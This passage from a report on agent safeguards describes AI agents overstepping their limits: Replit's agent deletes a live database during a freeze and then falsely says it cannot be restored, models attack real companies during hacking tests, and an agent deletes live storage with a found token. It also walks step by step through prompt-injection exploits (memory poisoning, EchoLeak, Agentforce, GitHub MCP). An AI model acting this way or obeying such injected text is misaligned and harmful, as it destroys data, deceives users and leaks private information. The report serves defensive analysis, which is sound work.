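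The strict side's warning applies here even to a judge that can only deny. A judge that reads the same document finds the same two claims about the fund and can't tell from the page which one is honest. Code can't tell either, but it can restrict the sources. For example, a rule might accept a risk rating only from a named regulator's database and let the agent use other documents as background. For more open questions, such as which hotel to recommend, the judge needs evidence from a source the attacker didn't write.

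### Poisoned memory

Many assistants keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can try to plant an instruction there. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of this attack and used code to score the results. In one, the assistant writes the instruction into a memory file that becomes part of its prompt in every later session. In the other, it adds a task to a list that the software makes it carry out at regular intervals, with no user present.

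The attack's success rate varied widely among the five models. It planted a recurring task in 3.3% of tests on GPT-5.4, 10% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on the open model Qwen3-235B. Every task planted on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran again in all five of the later sessions tested, and persistence did not decline steadily on any model. An attack with a modest success rate can therefore do a lot of harm, for example by sending out the user's newest private data every half hour.

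The researchers tried three defences that consist of text, each on three of the models:

- General advice in the prompt to treat stored notes with caution reduced planting of recurring tasks from 40% to 3.3% on GLM-5 and from 10% to zero on Claude. On Qwen3 it didn't help, and planting in the memory file rose from 66.7% to 83.3%.
- Telling agents that they could edit or delete suspicious entries led to no deletions at all.
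- Marking the stored notes as untrusted reduced planting, but rarely stopped an instruction that was already there.

By the time a planted instruction takes effect, it looks the same as a note the agent made for its user, so a judge that sees only the note has little evidence to use. It is better to check when the agent first proposes to save the note, because the software still has a record that the agent has just read an outsider's email. Code can do much of this checking. A monitor can refuse to save anything that derives from untrusted text, or hold it until the user approves. It can also check destinations when a stored instruction later runs, which would block a transfer to the attacker's address even if nobody had noticed the planted instruction.

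These rules can't handle every case. A user may want the assistant to remember a flight time from an airline's email, and a blanket ban on saving outside text would prevent that. An attacker can also plant a false preference, such as a favourite supplier, that later influences the assistant's advice without it making a forbidden call. A judge that can only deny is well suited to deciding whether a note should be saved. It can compare the proposed note with what the user asked the assistant to remember while it still has the original email, and if it refuses wrongly, the assistant only forgets a detail.

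## Incidents in deployed systems and the check that would have mattered

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the attacks and often wrote the rules. Deployed products have whatever checks their developers built, and seven cases from 2025 and 2026 show how those checks can fail. Three are demonstrations by security researchers, and a fourth is a pair of flaws in a coding agent that an attacker could have used. In the other three, nobody was attacking the agent, but errors by the agents and the people who set them up harmed organisations.

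| Case | Attack or error | What failed | Effect of an allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Error, deleted live data | No check existed | Would have passed the database tool |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Error, models broke into real systems | No check existed | A list of network addresses would have blocked it |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Error, deleted live data | Check too coarse | Would have passed a call to the company's own cloud provider |
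| Claude Code, 2025 | Flaws open to an attacker | Check too coarse | Existing list passed the commands |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Demonstration | Permitted destination open to the attacker | Existing list passed the request |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Demonstration | Permitted destination open to the attacker | Existing list passed the request |
| GitHub's MCP server, 2025 | Demonstration | Every action permitted, only the meaning wrong | Would have passed every tool |

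The harmful output was well formed in all seven cases, so a schema check would have stopped none of them.

Seven cases can't show how often checks succeed, because blocked attacks rarely lead to public reports and published failures tend to be striking. Aim Security and Invariant Labs, which found two of these flaws, also promote products that protect against them. Real harm can go unreported too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company at first reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

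### A freeze that no code enforced

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, tried it in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when the live system should not have changed. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

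The agent was under a freeze and had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing enforced it. The agent also had direct access to the live database during development, which SaaStr calls the biggest issue. An allowlist that included the database tool would have permitted the deletion. A rule against deleting records could have blocked it, but only if a monitor had enforced the rule.

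Replit responded by changing what the agent could reach. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Replit's documentation now describes separate databases for the published app and the editor. An agent in the editor can still make the same mistake, but it will destroy test data instead of live data.

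The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he then recovered it manually. The agent's claim, like the false closing message in the refund example, was text for the user, so a monitor on tool calls would have missed it. The agent later said it had panicked, but that explanation is also generated text and is poor evidence of why it deleted the data.

### A test network with an open connection

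Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability in capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. In July 2026 the company reported three cases in which a model had left the exercise and broken into real organisations' systems. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open.

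The exercise consisted of hacking, so the models had permission to run hacking commands, and a list of permitted tools would not have stopped the calls. Only the target of the calls was wrong, and a network rule that allowed connections only to the exercise's own machines would have blocked them. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

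In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company in four runs. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which apparently treated anything on PyPI as safe to install. Mythos 5 used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

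Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it revised that view and reported a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. The company now thinks the models were biased towards concluding that the internet they had reached was simulated, and were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

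Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three original cases. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The O'Reilly article's objection to model judges concerned text written by an attacker, but here the agent itself wrote the persuasive text. That text would not have affected a rule that compares network addresses.

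In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new practices for outside testers include:

- no internet access by default, with a check of the configuration before every evaluation
- API keys kept outside the environment where the model runs
- prompts that state which targets are in scope, phrased as instructions and not as claims about the environment
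- live monitoring that ends a run if the model goes outside its scope

In its own evaluations, Anthropic has added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape before the tool call runs.

Isolation would not have been enough in two other incidents from the same summer. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A test like that cannot simply block the network, so it needs a rule about which systems the model may touch. In the second, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The isolation failed Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof.

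### A token for domains that could delete data

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. In April 2026 its staff were using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem, and it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a Railway token it found elsewhere in the company's files. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

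Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms from Railway's side that the token covered the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Railway's software confirmed that the token was genuine and covered the request, so it carried out the deletion, as it would have for a script written by a person.

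Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ mainly in where they work. A narrower token limited to the test environment would have protected the live data. But one created to manage domains in the live environment might still have let the agent delete storage there, unless it also limited which actions the agent could take. Railway offers such action-level permissions for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

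Railway also provides an MCP server for agents, with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that aren't stored in a file. Abdelwahab writes that these tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. The PocketOS agent could run terminal commands and read the disk, so it called Railway's general interface directly. Better tools would not have prevented that call, but keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have.

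After the incident, Railway made deletions through its general interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website, and delayed the deletion of backups. These changes would not help with a leak, but they help with deletions even when every check passes, because the software doesn't need to determine whether the user wanted them.

The two accounts differ on the damage. According to heise online, PocketOS was operating from a three-month-old backup with large gaps, and some of its customers could not work without the missing data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back.

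### Safe commands that could send a file

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a terminal command, unless the command is on a list of safe ones. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this list as too broad in versions before 1.0.4. An attacker who could get text in front of the model could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user.

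The allowlist worked as written, but it did not enforce the intended meaning of "safe". Approving commands by name was too coarse, as in the earlier `grep` example, because a command can send data out without changing any file on the machine.

A later flaw arose in the checking code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) records that Claude Code parsed some shell syntax incorrectly when it tested whether a command was read-only, so a command could pass the test and then run arbitrary code. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz studied this kind of disagreement between monitor and executor. It is harder to prevent here because shell syntax is much more complicated than a tool call with named fields. Limits set by the environment where commands run would still apply when the parser makes a mistake. Anthropic fixed both flaws.

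### Trusted domains that led to an attacker

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a way to steal this data by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the researchers got past several defences in turn:

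1. The email's instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection detector did not flag them.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained sensitive data. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing them.
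4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from a list of trusted domains, most of them Microsoft's.
5. A Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch any outside address it received, so it passed the request and the data on to the researchers' server.

A monitor on Copilot's tool calls would have found only ordinary searches. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send an email by itself. The data left through Copilot's answer, because the browser acted on what it displayed. An application that shows a model's text therefore has to check the links and images in that text as it would check outgoing calls.

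The browser's allowlist blocked the researchers' own domain, but it failed because one permitted domain relayed requests to any address. Allowing only specific addresses at that domain would have prevented this, as would removing the relay. Data-flow labels could have blocked the request regardless of its destination, because the answer combined an outsider's email with internal files. Ravia considers that combination the main problem, and compares the email to an unprivileged program that uses a more powerful program's access.

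Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and completed the work that month. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who considered five months very long for such a flaw. Microsoft stated that the flaw had not affected any customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, and it did work on a real product, but their timeline reports no evidence that criminals used it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another flaw that could let an attacker extract information from Copilot over a network, this time classed as command injection.

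An allowlist in the browser helps only if the request passes through the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent made this request from the provider's servers, so only a check on the provider's side could have blocked it, and the user's browser and the employer's security software might have had no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests.

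Salesforce's Agentforce had a simpler version of the Copilot problem. Companies store customer records in Salesforce and can put a sales enquiry form on their public websites. The security company Noma found that an attacker could submit instructions through this form. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent would collect customer data and send it out in a web request, as SecurityWeek describes. Salesforce's policy allowed such requests only to trusted domains, but Salesforce had let one of those domains expire, so anyone could have bought it.

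Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, quotes Noma as saying the theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the domain policy. This is good evidence that a destination allowlist can work, because the model had already accepted the attacker's instructions and the only remaining barrier was an allowlist with one bad entry.

Salesforce took back the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), now enforces a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. The new list also needs maintenance, because an entry identifies a domain name, not its owner. A company needs to remove domains it no longer controls, or at least get a warning before their registration expires.

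### Private data in a public pull request

GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories. Its MCP server lets an agent work in any repository the user's credentials cover. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a leak in which every tool worked correctly and the data never left GitHub.

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one for a small game, and posted an issue containing hostile instructions on the public one. They asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the hostile issue and put information from the private repositories in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one, where anyone could read about the fictional user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South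 America.

A developer might want an agent to read issues, consult private code and open a pull request, so the agent's allowlist would have to include tools for all three. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

This was a semantic attack under the rules in force, but a stricter rule can block it without judging meaning. Invariant Labs proposes allowing only one repository per session. A monitor compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls, so once the agent has read the public issue, it cannot open a private repository. Credentials limited to the public repository would have the same effect here. Both measures would also stop legitimate work across repositories, such as copying a bug fix from a private project to a public one. A data-flow label would interfere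 less, because the agent could still read both repositories and the check would apply only when it tried to write private material somewhere public.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing its server. In August 2025, GitHub added a partial check. The server now scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as credentials (GitHub, 2025). If it finds a secret, it blocks the call by default, though most users can override the block. This would catch an access key copied into a pull request, but the salary and the moving plans would still get through because they are ordinary words with no format for a scanner to recognise.

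Sometimes the user wants to publish part of a private project, and the calls may then look just like the attacker's. Code can pause such a call because it moves private material to a public place. Whoever approves it has to read the contents of the pull request, since the repository name and tool will be the ones they expected.
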